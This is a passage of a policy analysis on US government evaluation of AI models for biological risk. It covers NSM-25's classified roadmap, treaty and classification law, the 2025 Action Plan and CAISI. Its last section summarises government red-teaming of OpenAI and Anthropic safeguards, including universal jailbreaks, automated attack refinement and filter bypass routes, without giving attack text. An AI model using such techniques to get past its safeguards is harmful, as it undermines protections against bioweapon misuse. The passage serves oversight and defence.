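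### The three biological tasks

The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and US AISI had to write the roadmap in consultation with the Defense Department and share it with the President's national security adviser. They had to consider how many classified evaluations to run and in what order, how to protect sensitive information during the tests, how to sustain the methods, and how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons work.

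Homeland Security had a continuing duty to provide information about threats, help judge whether a proposed evaluation was feasible, interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce the risk. This could have been the most useful of the three tasks, because the department has access to intelligence about attackers that laboratory tests can't supply.

Energy's pilot project had to provide "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities capable of conducting classified tests". It didn't have to conduct any. The department could have met the deadline with a secure room, suitable computers and a few biologists with clearances. Even if every agency had done everything on time, nobody would have been obliged to run a classified biological evaluation by any particular date. (The memorandum also has a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues", which may have contained further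 instructions.)

Most of the memorandum's biology subsection concerns work other than classified evaluations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists software for screening orders of synthetic DNA and voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data, among other provisions.

Officials seem to have given biology the slower timetable because NNSA already had a testing programme to expand, while no agency is publicly known to have had one for biology. They don't seem to have been less worried about biology. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an official said the office concentrated on chemical and biological threats partly because AI-assisted innovation was further along in those fields. The Energy Department was meanwhile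 preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

It was reasonable to start with a roadmap, because nobody had settled what classified knowledge would add to a biological test. But the schedule was slow compared with the pace of AI development, since Anthropic introduced its stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in the same month the roadmap was due.

### Sharing the results

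The memorandum required all agencies that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems to share the results with US AISI within 30 days of finishing. This rule probably covered biological tests, because it refers to "all agencies" and US AISI could hardly lead the government's biological testing without knowing what others had found. But the rule appears in the subsection on hacking and nuclear risks, so an agency could have argued that it did not apply to biology. Agencies still had to protect classified information, so they could presumably withhold it from US AISI staff who lacked the right clearance.

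The rule mattered more for biology than for nuclear weapons because the Department of Energy had to send the President a yearly assessment of its nuclear and radiological tests, but not of its biological ones. Any results from its biological pilot would have reached him through regular reporting only if US AISI had received them and included them in its own report.

US AISI's first report to the President was due by 21 July 2025, with further reports at least once a year. Each had to summarise the findings of safety assessments that the institute had run or received, state whether it had judged any precautions necessary and how well they worked, and assess whether the testing methods were adequate. Energy's report had to include a similar assessment of its methods. The memorandum did not require either agency to publish its report, and President Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second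 reports were due.

### How a test can resemble a weapons programme

The roadmap had to consider safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" evaluations and simulations "as offensive capability development". The instructions for testing models on hacking and nuclear weapons don't include this requirement. A secret biological test might suggest that the United States had changed its policy, because it gave up biological weapons in 1969. Secret tests in the other two fields would not, because the country openly has nuclear weapons and military hackers.

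A government scientist can ask an expert whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous agent would work, but the surest check is to follow them in a laboratory. The scientist would then be making a biological agent in a secret facility, and an outsider who didn't know the purpose couldn't distinguish this from the start of a weapons programme.

The law also depends on purpose. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had 187 member states according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), bans countries from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) quotes the treaty's definition, which covers biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a small sample of a pathogen to develop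 a vaccine, but a large stock of it could be illegal. The definition also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and mentions no protective exception for them.

Asking a chatbot questions and marking its answers produces no biological agent or weapon, so it seems well within what the Convention allows. The legal risk grows as evaluators move from text to laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development, or who publish the results, might inadvertently violate national security laws or the Convention. It describes the problem as especially serious for real-world uplift studies.

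A government can't easily prove that it is complying with the treaty, because the treaty has no formal verification system. Members instead exchange reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. These reports help only if governments include the programmes that other countries would worry about.

### The secret projects of 2001

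*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 4 September 2001) revealed that the United States had spent several years secretly imitating the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The work included a facility for producing biological agents, a model biological bomb and plans to make a new strain of anthrax, according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001). *US Government Admits Defensive Germ Research* (Infection Control Today) reported that the builders of the facility in the Nevada desert used only commercially available materials. They wanted to learn what an adversary could do with ordinary resources, which is close to the aim of an uplift study.

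The White House confirmed the research and called it purely defensive. Its spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said it complied fully with international agreements (RFE/RL, 2001). Officials added that the National Security Council and the relevant committees of Congress had known about it. Pentagon lawyers had also reviewed at least one of the projects and found it lawful, according to MDWiki's article *Project Jefferson*.

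All these checks took place inside the American government, so other countries could not assess them. Another online encyclopedia article, *Project Clear Vision*, states that the United States had left the bomb project out of its yearly declarations to other treaty members. If that is right, officials had bypassed the main channel for reassuring those members.

The disclosure came only weeks after the United States had rejected a protocol to strengthen the treaty with monitoring and compliance measures, which made matters worse. According to the National Security Archive, the administration said it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and worried about the effects on defensive research and confidential business information. After the disclosure, some people saw the secret projects as one reason for the refusal, because signing would have required the country to reveal whether and where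 it did defensive germ research, as The Times reported. This suspicion made the objection about protecting lawful research look like an attempt to hide something.

The diplomatic damage was apparently small. Brugger found little international reaction, although the Acronym Institute (2001) lists an Associated Press headline about Russian worries over the anthrax plan. The terrorist attacks of 11 September, a week after the disclosure, probably drew attention away from it. A similar disclosure in the future might do the American government more diplomatic damage, and a rival could cite the projects as a reason to keep its own research secret.

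American officials judge other countries in much the same way. In its 2025 annual report on arms treaties, the State Department raised concerns about Chinese military research on biology and toxins, and noted that the researchers were using AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). The department also complained that China had not disclosed details of offensive biological weapons. Chinese officials might be equally suspicious of a secret American project on how AI could help make such weapons, even if it produced only text, because they could not verify that.

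### Making classified tests less suspicious

The most common precaution in AI research is to replace the dangerous task with what the *International AI Safety Report* calls a "benign proxy task", such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. The novices at Los Alamos worked with ordinary laboratory bacteria for this reason. Proxies keep researchers well away from the treaty's limits, but researchers can draw conclusions about weapons only by assuming that someone who can do the harmless task could also do the dangerous one.

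A classified laboratory test could check that assumption, but a more direct test would more closely resemble weapons work. A compromise would be to use secret knowledge only to choose the proxies and mark written answers. Cleared experts could identify the steps that had defeated past weapons makers, and evaluators could test the model on harmless versions of those steps. This would still leave some uncertainty about whether the results carry over to real weapons, but probably less than if researchers chose the proxies from published papers alone.

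Evaluators can also avoid classification altogether. RAND (2024) apparently used no classified information in its study of AI and biological attacks, and noted that others had discussed the need for testers with security clearances. It left potentially harmful details out of its publication. Foreign governments can see that such work exists and read at least part of it, but evaluators who work this way can't use secret intelligence.

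If a test has to be secret, the government can still declare the programme. It could use the treaty's confidence-building reports to say that it tests AI models for biological risk, which department is responsible, and whether anyone makes biological agents as part of the work. The declaration need not reveal the questions or the results. Other countries couldn't verify it, but if details later leaked, they would concern a programme the government had already acknowledged. Legal review and briefings to Congress are also worthwhile, but the 2001 projects had both, and neither did much to reassure people outside the government.

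The memorandum required the roadmap's drafters only to share the document with the national security adviser. It did not require them to make their safeguards public. A secret safeguard might keep officials within the law, but it can't prevent a misunderstanding by foreign governments that don't know about it.

### What became of the roadmap and the pilot

No public trace of the roadmap or the pilot has come to light. Officials may have completed them anyway, since both concerned classified work and the memorandum didn't require officials to publish anything. The change of president may also have stalled them. All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office, so the work depended on an administration that had already revoked Executive Order 14110. The memorandum was still in force when the roadmap and the pilot were due.

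The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), issued three months after the pilot was due, describes how NNSA tests whether a model could help a country or a non-state group develop a nuclear weapon. It mentions no equivalent tests for biological risk, although it covers AI for genomics and automated biology laboratories. Its list of AI projects is not exhaustive, and the department might have left out a classified one.

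An undated U.S. Department of Energy web page, *AI*, states that the department "leads" the government's nuclear testing of frontier models but only "coordinates" on assessments of chemical and biological threats. Another, *What is Super Intelligence?*, makes the stronger claim that the department is "leading the way" in developing adversarial tests of AI systems, particularly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This could refer to a successor to the pilot, but the page groups the four threats together and doesn't name a biological project, so the claim may rest largely on the nuclear work.

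The agencies may also have done some of the planning through the TRAINS Taskforce, since it included every department the memorandum named for the roadmap. But the taskforce has not publicly claimed to have written a roadmap.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention testing models for biological risk. If officials had finished the roadmap, it probably lost its force with the rest of the guidance. Energy could have kept any secure facilities or cleared biologists it had assembled for the pilot under another programme, since it did not need NSM-25 to test a model with the developer's consent.

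## Whether the US government may classify what it finds about a private model

President Biden's 2024 memorandum called for classified tests of AI models but did not change the rules on what officials may classify. Those rules come mainly from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed on 29 December 2009. Under this order, the government can usually classify its own findings about a company's model if it can describe the harm that disclosure would do, but it generally can't classify what the company found on its own.

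The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it (ISOO, 2026). The office's director confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026) that the order sets the rules for all Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. Those rules may change, since an official advisory body spent 2025 evaluating options for structural reform (Public Interest Declassification Board, *PIDB CY2025 Report to Congress*, 2026).

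### The four conditions

The order's text, which appears in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, allows an official to classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official has "original classification authority", meaning the power to make the first decision that something is secret.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
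3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. Unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

The President, the Vice President and designated agency heads have the authority to classify information, and some of them can delegate it in writing to named officials or positions. The scientists who run a test will often lack it. If a government employee, contractor or grantee without the authority produces something that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to an agency that can classify it, which then has 30 days to decide.

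The list of subjects includes the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction; scientific matters relating to national security; and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security. Almost any serious finding about a model's help with biological weapons would fit at least one of these.

The fourth condition is harder to meet. The order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations, so an official must explain how publication would cause such harm, not just say that the subject is frightening. The official must not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to.

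However, the order presumes damage when the information came from a foreign government in confidence, or when the US government produced it under a joint arrangement requiring confidentiality. If the UK institute shares its biological findings in confidence, American officials could classify them more easily than identical findings of their own.

### Limits on the power

Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency". An "organization" presumably includes a company, so an official couldn't classify a model's bad result merely to protect its developer's reputation.

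The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This would protect a study of whether models can read figures in biology papers, but probably not one of whether they can help make a pathogen, because evaluators do that study for its relevance to national security.

Classification normally lasts 10 years if the classifying official can't set an earlier date, and it can last up to 25. Key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay classified longer. Ten years is too long for a model's score, which will be of little use once better models replace the one tested, but it may be too short for a workable method of making a dangerous agent.

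Enforcing these limits depends heavily on people inside the system. The order creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court, although anyone refused a document under the freedom-of-information law can ask a judge to review the refusal. Only people authorised to hold the information can formally challenge its classification, and if their agency rejects the challenge, they can appeal to an interagency panel. That panel also hears requests from the public to declassify documents, and ISOO reported in August 2026 that over 1,200 appeals were waiting.

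ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an Air Force notice that summer described high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials with original classification authority. An official who is unsure about a biological finding has a personal reason to classify it, because a leak would attract more blame than an unnecessary secret. The order provides penalties for wrongful classification only if the official acted knowingly, wilfully or negligently.

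### Derivative classification

Many people who mark documents as secret are applying a decision that someone else has already made. The order calls this derivative classification. Anyone who summarises, paraphrases or extracts classified information must carry its marking over to the new document. They need regular training but not original classification authority, and they don't have to decide again whether disclosure would cause damage.

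A Secret intelligence report might describe the laboratory step at which a group failed. If an analyst then writes that a new model can explain that step to a novice, and the sentence reveals where the group failed, the analyst must mark it Secret. This applies even if the model is on sale to the public and the analyst tested it with an ordinary account.

An agency can apply the same procedure to a whole programme by writing a classification guide, which lists what staff must classify and at what level. A guide on AI testing might cover all questions based on intelligence about attackers. Homeland Security's 2024 call for common "classification parameters" could have led to a guide like this. A guide would make decisions quicker and more consistent, but if its author defined a category too broadly, every tester who followed it would repeat the error.

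### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Executive Order 13526 explicitly leaves in place. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the definition covers private and academic research as well as the government's own, and that no official has to decide that a particular finding is secret.

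No American law automatically classifies privately produced information about biology. If a company's staff got a model to produce a correct warhead design, their record of it could be Restricted Data immediately, even if they had never spoken to the government, whereas a record of an equally dangerous biological method would only be a confidential company document. Mark and Scher find "no standing authority" for the government to classify AI research and conclude that Congress would have to create one.

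Even the nuclear rule rests on little case law. In 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it from unclassified sources, according to *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A district judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that free speech did not cover information that might destroy the conditions for any speech at all. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject.

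In this case, one judge stopped a magazine from publishing privately assembled technical information because he considered the danger extreme. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can constitutionally treat private research as secret from the moment it is created. The judge also relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically covered the information. The government would have no such statute to cite if it tried to stop a company from publishing a biological finding.

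### Other ways to restrict a finding

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials worried that open American science was helping the Soviet Union. Under the directive, the government may restrict the results of federally funded fundamental research only by classifying them, unless a statute provides for other restrictions. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, in contrast to proprietary research.

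Under NSDD-189, an agency that pays a university to study whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory shouldn't press the university to withhold an unclassified result. If the agency wants to keep the result from being published, it should classify it or find a law that restricts it. The directive gives much less protection to tests done before a model's release, because the developer supplies the model in confidence and scientists don't ordinarily publish results obtained that way. It also doesn't cover research that a company funds itself.

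Invention secrecy orders can restrict private work, but only through the patent system. Mark and Scher note that a 1917 statute let the patent commissioner keep certain privately developed patents secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the commissioner can order an applicant not to disclose an invention if, for example, a defence agency believes publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Applicants can be prosecuted for breaking the order and can claim compensation if they obey it.

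This law wouldn't cover a model's score or a list of its dangerous answers, because a test result isn't an invention. It might cover a new program for designing proteins or a new technique for removing a model's refusals. But a company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, and AI companies often prefer to protect their methods as trade secrets anyway.

The government can enforce a nondisclosure agreement even where the information itself would not justify a court order against publication. People with security clearances promise in writing not to reveal classified information, and some must also submit their writing for review before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without this review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the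 case, that the book contained nothing classified.

A developer's agreement with NIST's testing centre could also require both parties to keep unclassified findings confidential. If the agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, a common arrangement between federal laboratories and companies, the law lets the laboratory protect commercially sensitive joint results for up to five years. The parties don't have to describe any damage to national security, and the order's ban on hiding embarrassment doesn't apply because it restricts only classification. A confidentiality agreement therefore protects a company worried about a bad result better than an official's power to classify does.

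### Four findings

The table shows how the order would apply to four documents that biological testing might produce, assuming that each concerns a listed subject and that an official with authority is available to decide.

| Document | Did the government own, produce or control it? | Would disclosure do identifiable damage? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own red-team log | Usually not | Possibly, if it contains workable methods | The government can't classify it |
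| A government score on a public benchmark | Yes | Rarely | The government shouldn't classify it |
| A government report combining that score with secret threat information | Yes | Yes, for the threat information | The report is classified, at least in part |
| A company's copy of the government's findings | Yes, if the findings are the government's own work | Depends on the contents | The government can classify the findings but may have trouble restraining the company |

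The red-team log might be the most dangerous of these documents because it could contain successful jailbreaks and the model's full answers, whereas a benchmark score is only a number. But danger alone doesn't meet the order's conditions. If the company tested its own model for its own purposes, it owns the log and didn't produce it for the government. If it had done the same work under a government contract, the log would be information produced "for" the government, and an official could classify it.

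The hardest case is when the company voluntarily gives the government a copy of the log, because the order doesn't define "control". The 1995 order it replaced defined the term as the originating agency's authority to regulate access. On that narrow reading, the government doesn't control the log, since the company originated it and can still decide who sees it. A broader reading could borrow from *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a freedom-of-information case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency controls documents that come into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. The government would then control the copy as soon as it arrived.

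The narrow reading seems better. The order covers "knowledge" regardless of its physical form, so on the broad reading, if a company shared its log, officials could classify something the company discovered itself and still uses. Companies would then have good reason to stop sharing. But Obama's order omitted the earlier definition, and a government lawyer could cite that omission to support the broad reading. In practice, an agency could mark its own copy and its staff's comments as classified while accepting that the company's original remained unclassified.

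The second document is the kind US AISI published when it tested Claude and o1 on LAB-Bench. Government staff produced the scores, so the company's ownership of the model doesn't prevent classification. The government already keeps secret some flaws it finds in commercial software, under a procedure for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer. A previously unknown jailbreak found by government testers might qualify for similar treatment.

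Classifying a score on public questions would be much harder to justify, because once the model is on sale, anyone can run the same questions and get a similar score. The case for classification would be stronger if the model were unreleased, or if the developer had supplied a version with reduced safeguards, because outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Even then, an attacker would learn little from a score on ordinary research tasks except that one model is better than another. Commercial confidentiality is a more plausible reason for withholding such a score.

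Derivative classification largely determines how the combined report is classified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that information on biological and chemical risks from AI is often classified, particularly where it concerns use by states. A report that draws on classified information must carry the marking, but this doesn't automatically make every sentence classified. The order requires agencies to show which portions are classified and, whenever practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum. The public benchmark score could remain unclassified in the main text.

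Separating the two is harder when secret information determined the choice of questions. For example, a test might cover ten laboratory steps, one of which the government knows has defeated real attackers. The overall score would reveal little, but a results table that singles out that step could reveal what the government knows. The order also allows officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal a further connection that meets the conditions for classification. An agency could therefore withhold the table even if each row would be harmless by itself.

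Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump's June 2026 order directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced hacking abilities. If officials did the same for biology, they would have to decide whether an overall score was safe to release when the questions were not. A high score could be an important public warning, but outsiders could not judge what it meant without seeing the questions.

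### Stopping a company from publishing

Once officials classify a finding, they can share it only with company staff who have clearances, and the engineers best placed to fix the model may not be among them. NNSA avoided this problem with the nuclear classifier by keeping classified details out of its list of indicators.

The rules are less clear when officials hand over unclassified findings and later decide to classify them. Abel's *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?* distinguishes between reclassifying information that the government had officially declassified and classifying information for the first time after releasing it. Findings that a company received unmarked would fall into the second group. The order allows classification after release in some circumstances, but its administrative penalties apply only to government staff, contractors, licensees, certificate holders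 and grantees. A developer that only volunteered its model may be none of these.

The government could ask a court to stop such a company from publishing, but it would face a heavy burden because courts presume that a prior restraint, an order blocking publication in advance, violates the First Amendment. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that a court may block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They point out that the government had to go to court because the secrecy marking alone didn't restrain the newspapers.

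Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet this standard. They think a court would more readily accept the risk of biological weapons than the risk of losing control over AI, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But the ban concerned help to particular groups, so the case would be a better precedent for punishing someone who coached a terrorist than for stopping a company from publishing a test report.

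The outcome would probably depend on what the report contained. A workable recipe for a pathogen might meet even the Pentagon Papers standard, but a statement that a model outperformed virologists almost certainly wouldn't. If the company had signed a secrecy agreement, the government could argue, as in *Snepp*, that it was only enforcing a promise. That argument is strong for intelligence the company could have got only from officials, but much weaker for facts about its own model, which it could discover through its own tests.

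The government might find it easier to restrict a dangerous model than a report about its dangers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect written research and probably training algorithms, but not a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. They also think a licensing scheme with clear criteria, quick decisions and access to the courts could survive a First Amendment challenge. Such a scheme would need new legislation.

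A company's copy may also be subject to an order unrelated to classification. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to notify the White House before answering requests from Congress about their work for the executive branch. Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that the order applies to procurement contracts and doesn't expressly cover grants or cooperative agreements. A voluntary testing agreement might therefore fall outside it.

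Many developers also sell to the government, however, and the order's wording covers contractors' "communications or work with the executive branch", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). This could include their correspondence about test results, even if the tests weren't part of a contract. If the White House claims executive privilege over that correspondence, the developer must withhold it from Congress or risk losing its contracts. If Congress has issued a subpoena, withholding it could put the developer in contempt.

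## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order on its first day but kept US AISI, along with the voluntary agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute their models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST and kept the job of testing models for biological risk.

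### The new mandate

According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), one of CAISI's tasks is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and "lead unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

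The department didn't define "demonstrable". It probably chose the word to distance CAISI from more speculative worries, such as a model escaping human control. Lutnick's list matches the one in Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, except that it omits a model's ability to act autonomously. "Demonstrable" is an awkward standard for biology, because testing a model before release is meant to identify a risk before anyone demonstrates it in the world. A sceptical official could have used the word to drop biology, but the department prevented that by naming biosecurity as an example.

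The word "unclassified" preserved the division of labour in NSM-25, which had left classified testing to other agencies. CAISI could still help those agencies, since it also had to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services isn't named, although its experts had helped test o1. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, so it mostly has to keep biological results private through agreements with developers or by choosing not to publish them.

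Much of the rest of the mandate concerned foreign competition. CAISI would compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track how widely people used foreign models, and look for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later). It would also argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, yet promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, found this language "somewhat contradictory". The two aims are compatible if testers can warn a developer but can't stop a release, which was already how testing worked.

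### What the Action Plan recommends

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the administration published its general AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Agencies with expertise in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons would help.

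One reason the White House gave for testing American models is that the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in those models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By this reasoning, officials need to know what an American model can do in biology even if they trust its developer and its safeguards are excellent, since a foreign equivalent might have none. Capability evaluations are therefore at least as important as safeguard tests.

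A separate section on biosecurity warns that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make pathogens. Its main remedy is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. The White House recommended requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that check both the requested sequence and the customer, and enforcing this rather than relying on "voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. It proposed no such requirements for companies that build AI models. The section's last recommendation, that CAISI and national security agencies build and maintain evaluations, repeats one from the passage on frontier models word for word.

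Other parts of the plan could make biological misuse easier. The White House called for investment in cloud laboratories, including for biology, despite Homeland Security's 2024 warning about them, and the plan's biosecurity section proposes no checks on their customers. The plan also suggests sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands to help train future biological models, but doesn't mention the National Academies' proposal to watch new datasets for dangerous capabilities. Most of these genomes are presumably harmless, and both projects could benefit medicine and agriculture, but both were natural places to add precautions.

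### Compared with Biden's two documents

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | NSM-25 (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads on biological testing | NIST for guidance and benchmarks; Energy for evaluation tools | US AISI for unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and US AISI for the classified roadmap; Energy for the pilot | CAISI |
| Who assists | AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, as consultants to Energy | Defense on the roadmap; Homeland Security with threat information | Agencies with weapons expertise, national security agencies and research institutions |
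| Must companies take part? | They could choose whether to test but had to report any results | No | No |
| Classified work | No classified biological tests ordered | A roadmap and a pilot project | Secure computing for military and intelligence use; no classified biological tests |
| Deadlines | January 2024 for company reports; July 2024 for guidance and tools | April 2025 for seeking to test two models; May 2025 for the roadmap; July 2025 for the pilot | None |
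| Publication | Company results confidential by law | Reports to the President; no duty to publish | Evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, "as appropriate" |

The plan kept the basic arrangement of late 2024, in which a small centre at NIST tests models with the developers' consent and borrows expertise from other agencies. It gave the centre a larger role in assessing foreign models but set no timetable for its work. It also left out testing before release and classified evaluations, two elements of NSM-25 that mattered for biology. Developers nevertheless continued to give CAISI early access to their models in 2025.

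NSM-25 remained in force until June 2026, so the plan did not cancel classified evaluations by omitting them. The Department of Energy's pilot project for classified biological tests was due on 21 July 2025, two days before the White House published the plan. Officials may have thought it unnecessary to repeat an existing instruction, or they may have had little interest in one inherited from Biden.

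President Biden had ordered the Energy Department to build testbeds for assessing dangerous AI outputs, including biological ones. The Action Plan instead recommends that the department and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems and bring them to market, in areas such as farming, transport and healthcare.

### A recommendation is not a duty

The Action Plan's introduction calls its contents "policy recommendations". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery called them nonbinding goals in *White House releases “America's AI Action Plan”*, and the policy tracker AGORA, in *2025 AI Action Plan*, classes the document as applying mainly to the government. A developer that refused to let CAISI test its model would not have broken any rule. The White House also wrote that the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

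The plan carried more weight inside the government. CAISI belongs to the executive branch, so a White House recommendation is much like an instruction, and NIST later wrote that the President had "tasked" the centre through the plan. But the plan didn't specify how many models to test or by when, as NSM-25 had for US AISI, so nobody could easily show that CAISI had fallen short. Even the stricter rules on DNA orders needed further action, such as new conditions on research grants, before they would bind anyone.

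Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the passage on national security evaluations but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency actions. The first substantial public evidence of CAISI's work with American developers came in September 2025.

### The September 2025 accounts

On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how government testers had attacked their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint testing with UK AISI of protections against biological misuse. In the new testing, CAISI instead looked for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI also said that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but gave no results.

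Both governments tested Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get past Claude's protections. The tests almost certainly concerned biology, although Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) does not mention it. They covered the filters on Claude Opus 4, and eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports that Anthropic had added protections to that model in May 2025 to prevent its use in building biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's account is therefore the best public evidence, though indirect, that CAISI itself tested biological safeguards in 2025.

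| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the misuse safeguards | UK institute | CAISI and the UK institute |
| What they tested | Safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Several versions of the filters, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Models supplied | Versions with some protections removed | A range from wholly unprotected to fully protected |
| Inside information | Unreleased safeguard prototypes, internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Filter designs, known weaknesses, lists of prohibited requests and the filters' live scores |
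| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings from May to August 2025 | Daily communication at critical times |

This was far more access than US AISI had described in its reports on the upgraded Claude and o1. The governments could also test repeatedly. The UK institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. Both companies argued that ongoing testing uncovers more than a single test before release, which is plausible, since finding one flaw often helps a tester find the next.

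The testers mainly looked for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get past a model's protections on many harmful requests. These matter more than isolated failures because someone planning a biological attack would need answers to a long series of questions. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some were in the software around the model, some in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others in the filters, which OpenAI retrained. The institute also found ways for harmful material to enter or leave the product without any filter checking it.

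One universal jailbreak against Claude was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The government testers also built software that automatically improved attacks, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote that it was still using that result to improve its protections, so it may not have fixed the weakness by the time it published. OpenAI wrote only that "some" of the institute's reports had led to each kind of fix, so it is unclear whether it fixed every flaw.

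### How much safer did the models become?

According to OpenAI, the UK institute concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak that defeated all of them required sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic warnings. In normal use, those warnings would probably lead OpenAI to ban the account before the attacker had finished.

OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so the institute didn't directly measure how soon a real attacker would lose access. The conclusion depends on how quickly OpenAI acts on warnings and how easily a banned person can return. The testers also had inside knowledge that an outsider would lack, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary user could have done the same, though an outsider may have more time. Neither company published success rates for the biological attacks or how many hours they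 took, and OpenAI's figure of over 5,000 hours of testing covers three campaigns with various partners.

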